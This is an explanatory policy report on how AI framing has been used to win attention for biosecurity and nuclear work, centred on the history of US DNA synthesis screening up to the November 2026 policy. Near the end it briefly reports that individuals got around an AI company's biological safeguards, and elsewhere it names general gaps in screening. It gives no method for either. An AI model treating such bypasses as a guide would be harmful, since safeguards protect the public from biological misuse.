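# AI framing as a strategy for winning funding and political attention for biosecurity and nuclear work

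## What AI framing is and why it attracts attention

AI framing means presenting a biosecurity or nuclear proposal mainly as a response to risks or opportunities that artificial intelligence creates. It spread after about 2022, when chatbots based on large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text and generate new text) reached the general public, and AI became a subject for legislatures, foundations and diplomatic summits. Advocates had already promoted most of these proposals for decades to audiences that seldom stayed interested, and AI gave the advocates a new reason to raise them.

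Political scientists and sociologists were studying this kind of strategy long before anyone tried it with AI. Their theories give some idea of when it should work and how it can go wrong.

### Two older agendas

Biosecurity is the effort to prevent dangerous outbreaks, whether natural, accidental or deliberate, and to limit the harm when prevention fails. One of its standing proposals is synthesis screening. Companies make DNA and RNA to order from genetic sequences that customers send in. Screening means that the seller checks both the order and the customer, so that nobody can simply buy the parts of a dangerous virus. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, trace the worry, now about twenty years old, to the reconstruction of the 1918 pandemic influenza virus from synthetic DNA and to a buyer who, in 2006, got a fragment of smallpox DNA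 from a commercial supplier without adequate vetting. That same year, a US government advisory board recommended focusing policy on the point where a digital sequence becomes physical material.

The rest of the biosecurity agenda is older still. Disease surveillance is the routine gathering of data from clinics, laboratories and sewage to spot outbreaks early. Countermeasures are the vaccines, drugs, tests and protective equipment that stop outbreaks spreading, along with the stockpiles and factories that supply them. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975, bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It has no inspectorate to check that they comply, and diplomats have argued about this for most of the treaty's existence.

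Nuclear risk reduction also includes several kinds of work, among them arms control, crisis communication and securing nuclear command and control. Arms control limits the number, type or testing of weapons by treaty, usually with some way to check compliance. Crisis communication lets rival governments talk when each suspects the other of preparing to strike. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. Nuclear command and control consists of the people, sensors, communications and procedures that leaders rely on to use nuclear weapons or hold them back. Securing it means making sure that no false alarm, broken communication link or unauthorised person can start a war. Computers became part of this concern early. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly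 judged that the alarm was false.

Biosecurity and nuclear programs both need money to prevent disasters. Voters aren't grateful for a pandemic that never started, and a legislator who cuts the budget will probably be out of office before anyone can trace a disaster to the cut. Screening had this problem for years. Mehta and Hopkins count only two rounds of federal guidance, a decade apart, with no binding enforcement.

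### Changed threats, changed work, changed descriptions

An advocate who tells a funder that AI makes a project urgent may be describing any of three situations.

Sometimes AI has changed the threat, and screening is a fairly clear example. A seller can compare each order with a list of known dangerous sequences, but Mehta and Hopkins warn that AI tools make it easier to generate sequences that such lists miss. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), which reports on a roundtable of more than 50 specialists, describes a broader shift. Language models may lower the barrier for people with little training, while biological design tools (AI systems that help researchers design proteins and other biological parts) may expand what experts can attempt.

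The participants found it harder to say how much of this amounts to uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with an AI system than without it, because laboratory work depends on tacit skill and the evidence lags behind current models. One participant pointed out that the research shaping policy in 2025 was published in 2024 and used models from 2022.

Redirection means changing the work itself so that it deals with AI. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington non-profit that has worked on nuclear and biological dangers since 2001, now convenes experts on "AIxBio", shorthand for the overlap of AI and biology as a subject of security policy. NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum* has one working group on biological design tools and another on horizon scanning, risk assessment and evaluations. Neither group would have work to do if AI systems could not do biology. The forum's members include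 people from Google DeepMind, the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience and the research institute RAND.

Relabelling means changing how people describe a project while the work stays the same. It is harder to detect, because the outward signs are mostly headings and titles. For example, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *AIxBio* page lists a June 2026 paper called *U.S. Genomic Surveillance* among its publications on AI and biotechnology. Genomic surveillance means reading the genomes of pathogens from patients or sewage to track how they spread and change. Public-health laboratories did a great deal of it during the Covid-19 pandemic, before the present wave of AI. Listing the paper under AI therefore looks like relabelling from outside, but the evidence is thin, because laboratories do use machine learning on genomes and a website heading doesn't show whether the work behind it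 changed.

The same distinction applies to nuclear proposals. A hotline between two capitals doesn't change if its sponsors cite crises sped up by AI instead of accidental launches, but a study of how officers respond when software misreads satellite data is new work.

Programmes often mix the three. The Federation of American Scientists' list of policy options includes both a new capability for measuring uplift and stronger DNA synthesis screening, which advocates wanted anyway.

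Relabelling an existing project as AI-related can be honest. If AI raises the odds of an engineered outbreak, an old disease surveillance programme does protect people against an AI-related danger, and its staff can fairly say so without changing any procedures. The label is misleading if it implies that the project exists because of AI or does something specific about AI, when neither is true. Redirection can also go wrong, when capable people leave work that was reducing risk for work that only sounds current.

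### A test, and its limits

One question does a lot of the sorting: would this project be worth funding if AI added nothing to the threat?

Some notation helps to show what the question leaves out. Let H₀ be the harm to expect from biological or nuclear causes without AI, and H₁ the further harm that AI adds. A project removes a share r₀ of the former and r₁ of the latter, at a cost C in the same units. It is worth funding if

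r₀H₀ + r₁H₁ > C

The test is whether r₀H₀ > C still holds without the middle term. A project that passes is an AI-independent measure, a safeguard that would reduce risk even if AI added nothing to the threat. Its supporters can defend it without winning any argument about AI. Some participants in the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable described a similar idea, "no-regret" capacity for early detection, which reduces the consequences of many kinds of outbreak.

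A surveillance programme that costs 10 and prevents 12 units of ordinary harm would pass the test, whatever one believes about AI. A programme that costs 10 and prevents 6 units of ordinary harm and 8 of AI-added harm would fail, but it would still be worth funding if the estimate of 8 is right. Evaluations of whether a language model helps people make pathogens always fail because they prevent no ordinary harm (r₀ is zero), yet they could be the best use of a funder's money. When a project fails, a funder can therefore conclude only that the case for it depends on the AI-added harm, H₁, and needs evidence for H₁.

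A project can pass the test and still perform poorly. BioWatch, the US government programme to detect the release of biological agents in cities, had a rationale that didn't depend on AI, but its r₀ was disappointing. The Federation of American Scientists recounts that it struggled with false positives, often from naturally occurring microbes, and that people lost trust in it. The test also doesn't rank the projects that pass or settle their design. List-based screening, for example, may have a good r₀ but a poor r₁, in which case it makes sense to keep the programme and change the software. Nor does the test show whether the AI frame won the money, because the funder may never have considered the reasons the project deserves funding.

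### How attaching one issue to another works

Officials face far more problems than they can think about. In *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, Cairney (2018) reviews decades of research on how they respond and concludes that their attention follows their existing beliefs and other people's skill at persuasion more closely than the size of a problem. Large problems can therefore go unattended for years, and advocates have a reason to connect their work to issues that already have attention. Researchers use the term "salience" for how prominent an issue is in the minds of funders, legislators or the public at a given time.

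The best-known account of how attention turns into policy is political scientist John Kingdon's 1984 book on the US federal government. He described three largely independent streams. Problems gain and lose attention as events unfold. Proposals develop slowly among specialists, who argue over them, amend them and get used to them. Politics (elections, the national mood, changes of administration, pressure from interest groups) determines whether anyone in power has a motive to act. A policy window is a short period when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide.

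In Kingdon's account, officials have no time to commission a solution once a policy window opens, so the winning proposal is usually one that somebody wrote years earlier for another reason. Advocates "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand", in a line that Cairney quotes. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) traces the idea to a 1972 paper that described organisations as containing, among other things, "solutions looking for issues to which they might be an answer".

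Applied to AI, the sequence runs roughly as follows. A new model or an alarming test result draws officials' attention to AI. They want to be seen doing something but have few worked-out measures to choose from. A biosecurity advocate offers a measure that specialists have already scrutinized for years and explains how it addresses the AI problem. If someone with authority has a motive to act, the measure goes through. Officials then turn to other issues. Both sides benefit, because the advocate gets an audience and the official gets something concrete to do about a technology that is otherwise hard to legislate for.

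Kingdon's scheme is hard to test because it is loose enough to fit almost any success after the fact. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, found 3,459 articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited the framework, but only 334, about one in ten, went beyond a passing reference and applied it. Mehta and Hopkins do apply it to synthesis screening, and they name three things that drew attention to the gaps in screening: the pathogen reconstructions, the coronavirus pandemic and AI. A policy window that opens while everyone is talking about AI may therefore have other causes too.

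Kingdon explains timing, but sociologists of protest have better terms for explaining why some listeners accept the connection and others don't. *Frame Alignment Processes, Micromobilization, and Movement Participation* (Snow, Rochford and colleagues, 1986) draws on fieldwork with two religious movements, the peace movement and several neighbourhood movements. It uses "frame" to mean a way of interpreting events that picks out what matters and what people should do about it. One process it identifies is frame bridging, which *Framing Processes and Social Movements* (Benford and Snow, 2000) defines as linking frames that are "ideologically congruent but structurally unconnected". People who fear an AI catastrophe and people who fear an engineered pandemic already think alike in many ways, but they had separate organisations, meetings and donors, and AI-bio gives them a shared subject.

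In frame extension, unlike bridging, a group expands its cause to include concerns that matter to the people it hopes to recruit. A biosecurity organisation that starts a programme on AI models is doing something close to extension. Benford and Snow report that extension tends to cause internal disputes over ideological purity, efficiency and turf.

They also argue that a frame persuades when listeners find it credible and it touches something they already care about. Credibility depends on whether the group's claims and actions are consistent, whether events seem to fit the frame, and whether the speakers have standing. To strengthen its standing, the American nuclear disarmament movement of the 1980s put former members of the defence establishment, such as Admiral Eugene Carroll and Daniel Ellsberg, on its platforms. The same research found that when activists stressed how severe and urgent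 the nuclear threat was, they came to feel less able to do anything about it, and kept going by talking about duty instead.

Both theories grew out of domestic politics. Jinnah (2011), in *Climate Change Bandwagoning*, looked at the same behaviour among international regimes, the treaties, secretariats and habits of cooperation that govern an issue between states. As climate change became central to diplomacy, people working on forests, biodiversity, fisheries, desertification, security and human rights strategically linked their issues to it. The link was attractive because climate was getting attention at major diplomatic meetings. In the summer of 2009 alone, Jinnah notes, it featured in US–China talks, a week-long UN summit and the G8 meeting at L'Aquila.

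This precedent is probably the closest to AI framing, since the causes that linked themselves to climate change had their own treaties and experts and did not need it to exist. Jinnah treats climate politics as both shaping the other regimes and being changed by its links to them. The essay's subtitle lists regime "design, maintenance, and death", and the last is relevant to AI framing because a field that describes itself entirely in terms of a bigger one invites the question of why it needs a separate budget.

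### Why the attention should fade

In *Up and Down with Ecology*, Anthony Downs (1972) proposed that public attention to most domestic problems in America follows a five-stage cycle. First, a problem worries some experts, but the public ignores it. Second, a dramatic event alarms the public, and people are confident that the country can fix the problem quickly. Third, people discover what a solution would cost and that many of them benefit from the arrangements causing the problem. Fourth, interest declines as some people get discouraged, some feel threatened and some get bored, and by then another issue is usually alarming the public. Fifth, the problem gets little attention, though interest occasionally revives.

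Downs thought only some problems go through this cycle, namely those that most people do not suffer from directly, that arise from arrangements benefiting a majority or a powerful minority, and that are not exciting in themselves or have stopped being so. The last condition reflects how people consume news, since a problem must be "dramatic and exciting to maintain public interest", a line quoted in Simonpoli's (2023) study guide to the theory. Biosecurity fits this description well between outbreaks, and nuclear risk fits it between crises. AI itself fits less well. Hundreds of millions of people use it, many worry about their jobs, and new models keep making news, so the public may take longer to get bored. Downs gives no timetable, but if he is right, attention to AI will fall at some point, and attention to its most frightening hypothetical uses will quite possibly fall sooner.

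He was less gloomy about what remains after the excitement passes. Agencies and programmes that governments set up during it "almost always persist", he wrote, and parts of an old problem may attach themselves to whichever problem dominates next. That second point is a fair description of AI framing fifty years later. His example of persistence was the Office of Economic Opportunity, an anti-poverty agency that had outlived the enthusiasm for the War on Poverty, but Congress replaced it within a few years.

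The general claim has held up better. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) counted 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Almost every policy area had at least one clear peak decade for these changes. In the areas where the years before and after the peak could be compared, activity was on average 66 per cent higher after it than before. Counting reorganisations is a crude measure, and it doesn't show how much money the agencies had or whether they did any good. Still, the result suggests that a burst of attention can have a lasting effect if somebody uses it to set up an institution before the attention fades.

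None of these writers had AI in mind, so the predictions below are extrapolations from their work.

| Theory | Prediction for AI framing | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Kingdon's three streams | The measures that win are mostly ones that specialists had worked out before the surge of interest in AI | Governments adopt measures new to the AI period just as readily |
| Frame bridging (Snow and colleagues) | The frame works best on people already worried about AI, and for proposals with an obvious link to it | Proposals with a remote link to AI gain as much as those with a close one |
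| Bandwagoning (Jinnah) | Influence runs both ways: AI policy takes on biological and nuclear items, and the older fields drift towards AI | The older fields gain money and attention while their agendas stay as they were |
| Issue-attention cycle (Downs) | Attention falls after a peak, while laws, agencies and programmes from the peak survive at a lower level | Attention stays high for many years, or the institutions disappear along with it |

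### Three ways it can go wrong

Dependence on political interest in AI is the risk that follows most directly from Downs and Kingdon. A proposal that reaches the agenda because of AI can lose its place when AI politics changes, even if the underlying danger has not. This nearly happened to screening in 2025, when the Trump administration withdrew the AI executive order behind the federal screening framework and, as Mehta and Hopkins describe, put the framework's standing in doubt. Downs's theory suggests using the attention to secure a statute or standing programme before it fades, though this is difficult to do.

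Backlash against AI framing comes from a loss of credibility. Benford and Snow's conditions for a persuasive frame imply that a warning can lose its audience if events do not seem to bear it out or if the speaker appears to gain from the alarm. Successful prevention makes this worse, because an averted catastrophe looks the same as one that was never coming. A listener who decides that someone exaggerated the AI danger may also discount the older biological or nuclear danger that person was describing.

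Distortion happens when the borrowed frame starts to determine what work is done or what experts say the threat is. This has happened in biosecurity before. In the 1990s, and much more after the attacks of September 11, 2001, fear of bioterrorism opened a policy window in Washington. *Bioterrorism, fear, and public health reform* (Avery, 2004) describes how advocates of better public-health infrastructure in the United States tried to use it. Their proposal was sound and the government was receptive, but in Avery's account the resulting bioterrorism programme displaced their goals because they had attached them to the wrong policy stream. The equivalent today would be a surveillance budget that funds sensors for engineered pathogens but no improvements to county laboratories.

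## Whether AI concern moved DNA synthesis screening in Washington

Synthesis screening is the best test of AI framing so far, because the proposal is much older than the current interest in AI. A Harvard biologist circulated a version of it in 2004, and the US government published voluntary guidance in 2010. Federal activity stayed low for years, then rose sharply from about 2022. AI concern could explain the rise, but so could the pandemic, growing rivalry with China and the discovery of an illegal laboratory in Nevada, which all drew Washington's attention in the same period.

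### How a seller screens an order

An order for DNA is a string of letters, each standing for a chemical unit called a nucleotide. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes the screening method that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) recommended in 2010. The seller's software looks for stretches of 200 letters whose closest match in a public database is a pathogen or toxin that the government already controls. It also translates the order into the proteins that the DNA could encode, because quite different strings can encode the same protein.

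When an order produces a match, a human expert reviews it, and the seller asks who the customer is, where they work and what they want the material for. Warning signs include an odd payment method or a purpose that doesn't fit the customer's job. If the answers don't resolve the concern, the seller contacts the FBI.

The length of the stretches that the software checks matters a good deal. If it checks only long ones, a determined buyer can order short pieces and join them up. In 2006 a *Guardian* reporter bought a fragment of the smallpox genome that was 78 letters long, out of about 185,000, and sellers generally did not check orders that short. Short stretches are more likely to match harmless organisms by chance, so checking them produces more false alarms, each of which takes up an expert's time. Screening is also a growing share of a seller's costs, because DNA has become much cheaper.

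### Twenty years of mostly voluntary rules

In 2002, scientists at Stony Brook University made live poliovirus from published sequence data and mail-order DNA. Some DNA sellers were already screening orders by then. In 2004, the Harvard biologist George Church proposed that sellers check every order and that the government license the machines and ingredients used to make DNA.

DNA synthesis companies formed their first screening consortium in 2006, for both commercial and public-spirited reasons. A 2004 law had made synthesizing smallpox a crime with a minimum sentence of 25 years, and it defined smallpox so broadly that it arguably covered the virus used in the vaccine. Sellers worried that filling an innocent order could make them accomplices to a felony. According to Epstein and colleagues, the founders wanted sensible regulation in place before anything bad happened, partly to avoid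 more laws like that one.

In December 2006 the federal biosecurity advisory board recommended setting common mandatory screening standards and having federally funded researchers buy only from companies that met them. The government chose voluntary guidance instead, which was easier to update and needed no regulator. A 2015 report from the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics research centre, found that most companies complied voluntarily. The report noted that federal grantees and contractors were a very large share of American customers, so a condition on their funding would give companies a strong reason to screen, but the government still didn't impose one.

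The revision that led to binding rules began in 2018, when the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy started a review of the 2010 guidance. That January, Canadian researchers had published a method for building horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA. The review stalled, and HHS restarted it in August 2020 by requesting public comments. A draft followed on 29 April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release. The draft cut the screening window for most orders from 200 letters to 50, added RNA and single-stranded DNA, and covered benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory.

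HHS issued the final version of its screening guidance in October 2023. In the Federal Register (2023), it explained the guidance in terms of laboratory technology, noting that researchers can now easily convert one type of nucleic acid into another and that benchtop machines have become common. By the time AI became a major political subject, officials had already worked out most of what a screening rule should contain, but they had not required anyone to follow it.

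### The AI order turned guidance into a condition

The first federal document in this history with AI in its title is a letter that Representative Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, sent to the national security adviser and the head of OSTP on 25 October 2022. She urged them to address biosecurity risks caused by AI. The following July, she and Senator Ed Markey introduced the Securing Gene Synthesis Act, which did not become law.

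President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, had much more effect. It told OSTP to write a framework for screening and told the agencies that fund research to make compliance a condition of their grants. It also directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to develop technical specifications and the Department of Homeland Security to work out how to stress-test screening systems. Science|Business' *US launches new controls to guard against AI* quotes Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) welcoming the order at the London launch of NTI's own report on AI and biotechnology.

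OSTP released its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* in April 2024 and revised it in September. Researchers with federal money would have to buy from suppliers that said they screened orders, verified the customers behind risky orders, reported suspicious purchases and kept records for at least three years. Epstein and colleagues call this the first federal requirement for sequence screening. It was due to take effect on 26 April 2025.

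The strongest evidence that AI framing worked is that the AI order imposed a funding condition the advisory board had recommended 17 years earlier. The White House had two more obvious places to impose it in the autumn of 2022, an executive order on biotechnology and a national biodefense strategy. Mehta and Hopkins list both as screening actions, but neither imposed the condition.

The AI order probably brought the screening requirement forward, though it is unclear by how much. HHS was still working on its new guidance in autumn 2022, and officials had a finished standard to enforce by the end of October 2023. The next suitable executive order might therefore have included the requirement whatever its subject. However, the 2010 guidance was also a finished standard, and nobody attached a funding condition to it in 13 years.

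### A biology order, a Senate bill and an open letter

The Trump administration revoked the AI order in January 2025, but the president continued work on screening through his order of 5 May 2025, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. That order is mainly about dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that make a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible. It also directed OSTP to revise or replace the screening framework, with stronger enforcement. Mehta and Hopkins note that it raised the possibility of covering buyers who receive no federal money.

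Senators Tom Cotton (R-Arkansas) and Amy Klobuchar (D-Minnesota) introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741) in January 2026. It would direct the Commerce Department to require screening of customers and orders across the DNA synthesis market and to compile a list of dangerous sequences. Mehta and Hopkins call it the first bipartisan bill to require screening in the private sector.

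Descriptions of this bill varied a lot by speaker. Reuters' *US lawmakers introduce bill to screen sales of potentially dangerous synthetic DNA* (2026) quotes both sponsors. Klobuchar warned that people could misuse genetic material to make bioweapons, and Cotton said American biotechnology was too important to "fall into the hands of bad actors" or suffer under outdated policies. Neither quotation mentions AI, although the article's summary lists AI-designed genes among lawmakers' concerns.

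Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington group that campaigns on AI policy, endorsed the same bill in a press release by Rocco, *Cotton, Klobuchar Intro Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act*. Its full headline describes the bill as meant "to Address AI-Era Biosecurity Risks". *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step*, by Evans, Lim and Jeffery (2026) at the Federation of American Scientists, traced the bill partly to a recommendation from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress set up to advise on biotechnology and security. Here, then, an ally added the AI label to the bill, and this relabelling is defensible because screening does bear on AI-related danger.

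In June 2026, leaders of AI companies signed an open letter asking Congress to make DNA synthesis screening and record-keeping mandatory, and to do so in the current session. Two think tanks, the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation, organised the letter. The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI, alongside Nobel laureates, former defence officials and executives of companies that make DNA.

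The signatories used AI to argue that screening was urgent, but they presented screening as worthwhile regardless of one's view of AI. The version of the letter in Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) cites AI systems that outperform PhD-level virologists on questions about laboratory procedures. It then concedes that the evidence on present-day threats is "genuinely mixed" and adds that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI". Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher known for scepticism about claims for AI, also signed the letter, which he might not have done if it had relied on a forecast about AI.

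The trade publication GEN printed the letter with an introduction that was less restrained than the letter itself. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) describes the aim as combating "the development of biological weapons at the scale of AI". The difference is easy to miss, and most busy readers will have seen only the introduction.

The letter's signatories have not yet got what they asked for. Fortune (2026) described S. 3741 as moving slowly through Congress when the letter came out. A House bill, H.R. 10197, appeared on 31 August. The bill-tracking site PolicySoup shows it in committee (*H.R. 10197 (119th)*, 2026).

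### The policy of November 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, the replacement that the May 2025 order had called for. It was 15 months late, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis the Nuclear Threat Initiative published a week later. The policy was already required before the open letter existed, so the letter can't have caused it, though it may have helped to get it finished.

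Anyone who receives federal life-sciences money, directly or through another grantee, must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and benchtop synthesis machines, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must check every order of 50 or more nucleotides with screening software that NIST has verified, confirm who their customers are, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must not run a job unless a verified screener has authorised it, with limited exceptions for offline use. The 2024 framework let suppliers attest to their own compliance. NIST will now test screeners and suppliers by trying to get dangerous orders past them. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years. The requirements take effect in stages and apply in full from October 2027.

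Most of this has a long history. Setting NTI's summary of the policy beside the chronology in Epstein and colleagues gives the following.

| Part of the 2026 policy | Where it appeared earlier |
|---|---|
| Federal grantees buy only from compliant suppliers | Advisory board report, 2006 |
| Suppliers report suspicious orders to the FBI | Protocol that the first industry consortium, founded in 2006, worked out with the FBI |
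| Controls on benchtop machines | Policy options report, 2007; HHS draft, April 2022 |
| Suppliers keep records for eight years | Industry protocol, 2009; HHS guidance, 2010 |
| Government maintains a list of dangerous sequences | Requests in public comments on the 2010 guidance, which HHS turned down |
| Screening window of about 50 nucleotides | Public comments after the 2020 request; HHS draft, April 2022 |
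| Government tests whether screening works | AI executive order, October 2023, though Church's 2004 proposal described how to test a system |

Only the last row comes largely from the AI period, as Kingdon's account of ready-made solutions would predict. This finding should reassure anyone who fears that AI enthusiasts wrote the rules. It also means the policy addresses AI-designed sequences only as well as NIST's tests do. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) cites NIST's warning that current screening tools could fail to detect novel sequences of concern designed with AI.

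Specialists have found other gaps, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王 2026), which summarises reporting by the journal *Science* for Chinese readers. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy but objected that an attacker could buy many fragments of under 50 base pairs from different suppliers and assemble them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the rule on benchtop machines covers only new ones, and that people can alter DNA in many ways without synthesizing it from scratch. She wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help in any pandemic. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would have the money to do so much work so quickly.

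### What still has no statute

No federal law requires American DNA sellers in general to screen their orders. Statutes restrict certain pathogens and toxins, some of their genetic material and some exports, so a company can break the law by shipping a restricted sequence to an unauthorized recipient. But the duty to screen for such sequences comes from the November policy, which applies to sellers only through customers who receive federal money.

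A privately funded laboratory, a company spending its own money or an individual can therefore buy from a supplier that does not screen. Suppliers who serve both kinds of customer may well screen everyone, since running two systems is inconvenient. Suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative argues, and they can undercut competitors who do. A later president can also rewrite the policy without Congress's approval, and NIST's duties under it are "subject to the availability of funding".

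S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 could close most of this gap. NTI wants their sponsors to merge them and Congress to pass the combined bill early in the term that begins in January 2027. So far, AI concern has coincided with a good deal of executive branch action but no screening statute, which is a poor result if the strategy was meant to make screening permanent.

### Counting the actions that name AI

Mehta and Hopkins support their account of accelerating policy with a table of American screening actions. They count three federal actions from 2006 to 2018 and 18 since 2022. If AI had driven the increase, one would expect AI to appear throughout the second group.

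AI appears in four of the 18 titles: Eshoo's letter, the 2023 executive order, a February 2024 NIST announcement about safety tools to defend against AI misuse, and the Department of Homeland Security's March 2024 AI roadmap. The other 14 include bills on gene synthesis, a letter from members of Congress, a Pentagon review of biodefense and two publications of the biotechnology commission.

The titles understate AI's role. OSTP wrote the April 2024 framework because the AI order required it to. NIST's programme on synthetic DNA, also among the 18, includes work on ways to reduce risks from AI design tools, according to the Congressional Research Service. That brings the count to six. Eshoo's gene synthesis bill could reasonably be counted as a seventh, since she had written to the White House about AI and biosecurity nine months earlier. Searching the full texts would no doubt turn up more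 mentions, but a paragraph on AI in a long strategy document is weak evidence that AI was the reason for writing it.

Even if none of the six clear cases would have happened without AI, 12 other federal actions took place between September 2022 and January 2026. That is about three and a half a year, compared with one every four years before 2018, so explicit concern about AI can't account for most of the increase. But the six cases include the only action before 2025 that put a purchasing condition on federally funded researchers, and this comparison counts it the same as a letter.

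The table has other problems. It lists a House bill on nucleic acid standards twice because its sponsors reintroduced it in a new Congress. It also leaves out HHS's 2020 request for comments, the 2022 draft and the final guidance of October 2023, even though much of the later policy came from them. Adding them makes the acceleration look less sudden and moves its start to before most politicians were thinking about AI.

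### Other reasons for the surge

COVID-19, one of the causes that Mehta and Hopkins name, is the most obvious alternative explanation. The pandemic may have revived the HHS review, which began in 2018, stalled, and restarted in the first summer of the pandemic. Its influence on the May 2025 order is clearer. That order, on which current screening policy rests, concerns gain-of-function research, which became a national political issue largely because of the argument over whether the virus had escaped from a laboratory. COVID-19 is therefore a more likely source than AI concern of the legal basis for screening policy since 2025.

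Rivalry with China helps to explain why Republicans such as Cotton took an interest. Mehta and Hopkins note that in 2022 American intelligence agencies began consistently including biological weapons threats from Russia, China, Iran and North Korea in their public annual assessments. Reuters reports that a House committee had renewed its concerns about GenScript Biotechnology, a gene synthesis company with ties to China, and that members of both parties wanted to require export licences for gene sequence data sent to China. Supporters of screening have adapted to this audience. The Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* presents a universal rule as help for domestic industry. AI is evidently one of several frames that advocates choose among to suit their audience. But hostility to China could just as easily have produced only trade restrictions,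 and some of the largest Chinese suppliers, including BGI, already belong to the main industry screening consortium.

Industry support made legislation easier, but it doesn't explain the timing, because companies had been asking for workable rules since 2006. Their preferences explain the form of the current proposals. When Maryland considered a bill to create its own certification scheme in 2021, the state's technology council opposed it, arguing that only the federal government should regulate screening, and the sponsors withdrew the bill. Large firms now want a national rule that also binds their cheaper competitors.

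The illegal laboratory is the weakest of these explanations. Federal agents found the lab, run by Chinese nationals, near Las Vegas, and Mehta and Hopkins report that the discovery led to calls for tighter measures, especially for Chinese suppliers. They describe the incident as recent, so it came too late to explain an increase that started in 2022, and they don't connect it with orders for synthetic DNA. It probably helped politicians explain the problem on television.

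The causes worked together, and credit can't be divided cleanly among them. Most plausibly, technical change and the pandemic led to the old guidance being rewritten, AI concern made screening a condition of federal funding in 2023, and a coalition with several motives, including AI, kept it going after 2025. If AI concern had been the only motive, screening would probably have disappeared along with the AI order.

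### Why AI companies back a rule for DNA sellers

The heads of AI companies who signed the open letter were asking Congress to regulate companies other than their own. The Congressional Research Service makes the same point about the November policy, which puts the burden of compliance on DNA suppliers and their customers and "not necessarily" on the developers of AI models or biological design tools. A cynic would say that the AI companies get credit for taking biological risk seriously, pay nothing, and gain an argument against stricter rules for their own products, which is that what a chatbot tells people matters less if sellers stop dangerous orders.

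This point has some merit. DNA companies and, through NIST, taxpayers have to pay for software that can catch AI-designed sequences. The open letter contained no requests for the AI developers who help create this problem.

The companies nonetheless have a good case for screening on its merits. An AI company's safeguards apply only to its own models, so they can't stop an attacker who uses a rival's model, an openly downloadable model with its safeguards removed, or no AI at all. An attacker who needs synthetic DNA still has to get it from a supplier or a machine. The supplier also has better information for judging a customer, such as a name, an institution and a delivery address, while an AI company may have little more than an account and some text.

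Restrictions on models can also hinder legitimate research, because vaccine researchers ask many of the same questions as people with bad intentions. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that individuals had got around its biological safeguards. It described them as working scientists and did not assert that they meant any harm. The episode supports the companies' argument for screening DNA orders, since the safeguards were bypassed and the people they obstructed may have been doing legitimate work. The companies may also have a commercial motive. Biologists are valuable customers, and companies could let their models answer more questions about biology if society could rely on screening at the point of sale.

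AI companies have also proposed rules for themselves, which suggests they weren't only trying to push the burden onto DNA sellers. Anthropic's policy proposals of June 2026 would have frontier developers test their models for catastrophic risks, publish the findings and answer to a government agency, alongside separate measures to make society more resilient. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that OpenAI asked in September for mandatory testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluations before release. However, asking for rules commits a company to little, and large developers can bear the cost of such rules more easily than small ones.

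OpenAI's endorsements later that month are harder to interpret. According to Reuters' *OpenAI soutient les projets de loi présentés au Congrès américain concernant l'IA* (2026), the company backed three biology bills: the Scale Biology Act, the AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act and the Web of Biological Data Act. It said they would help stop AI models from accelerating the threat of biological weapons and synthetic viruses. It also backed a provision of the FRONTIER Act that would require leading AI companies to bring in independent evaluators.

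S. 3741 is not on that list, which doesn't mean that OpenAI opposes it, since Altman had already signed a letter in favour of mandatory screening. But two of the three titles are about biological data. One bill of this type, S. 4069, would have NIST set standards so that biological datasets are ready for use in AI models, according to the Congressional Research Service. Such standards could well help science, and would certainly help companies that train models on biology. Presenting them mainly as protection against bioweapons applies AI framing to a measure whose most direct effect may be to make AI better at biology.

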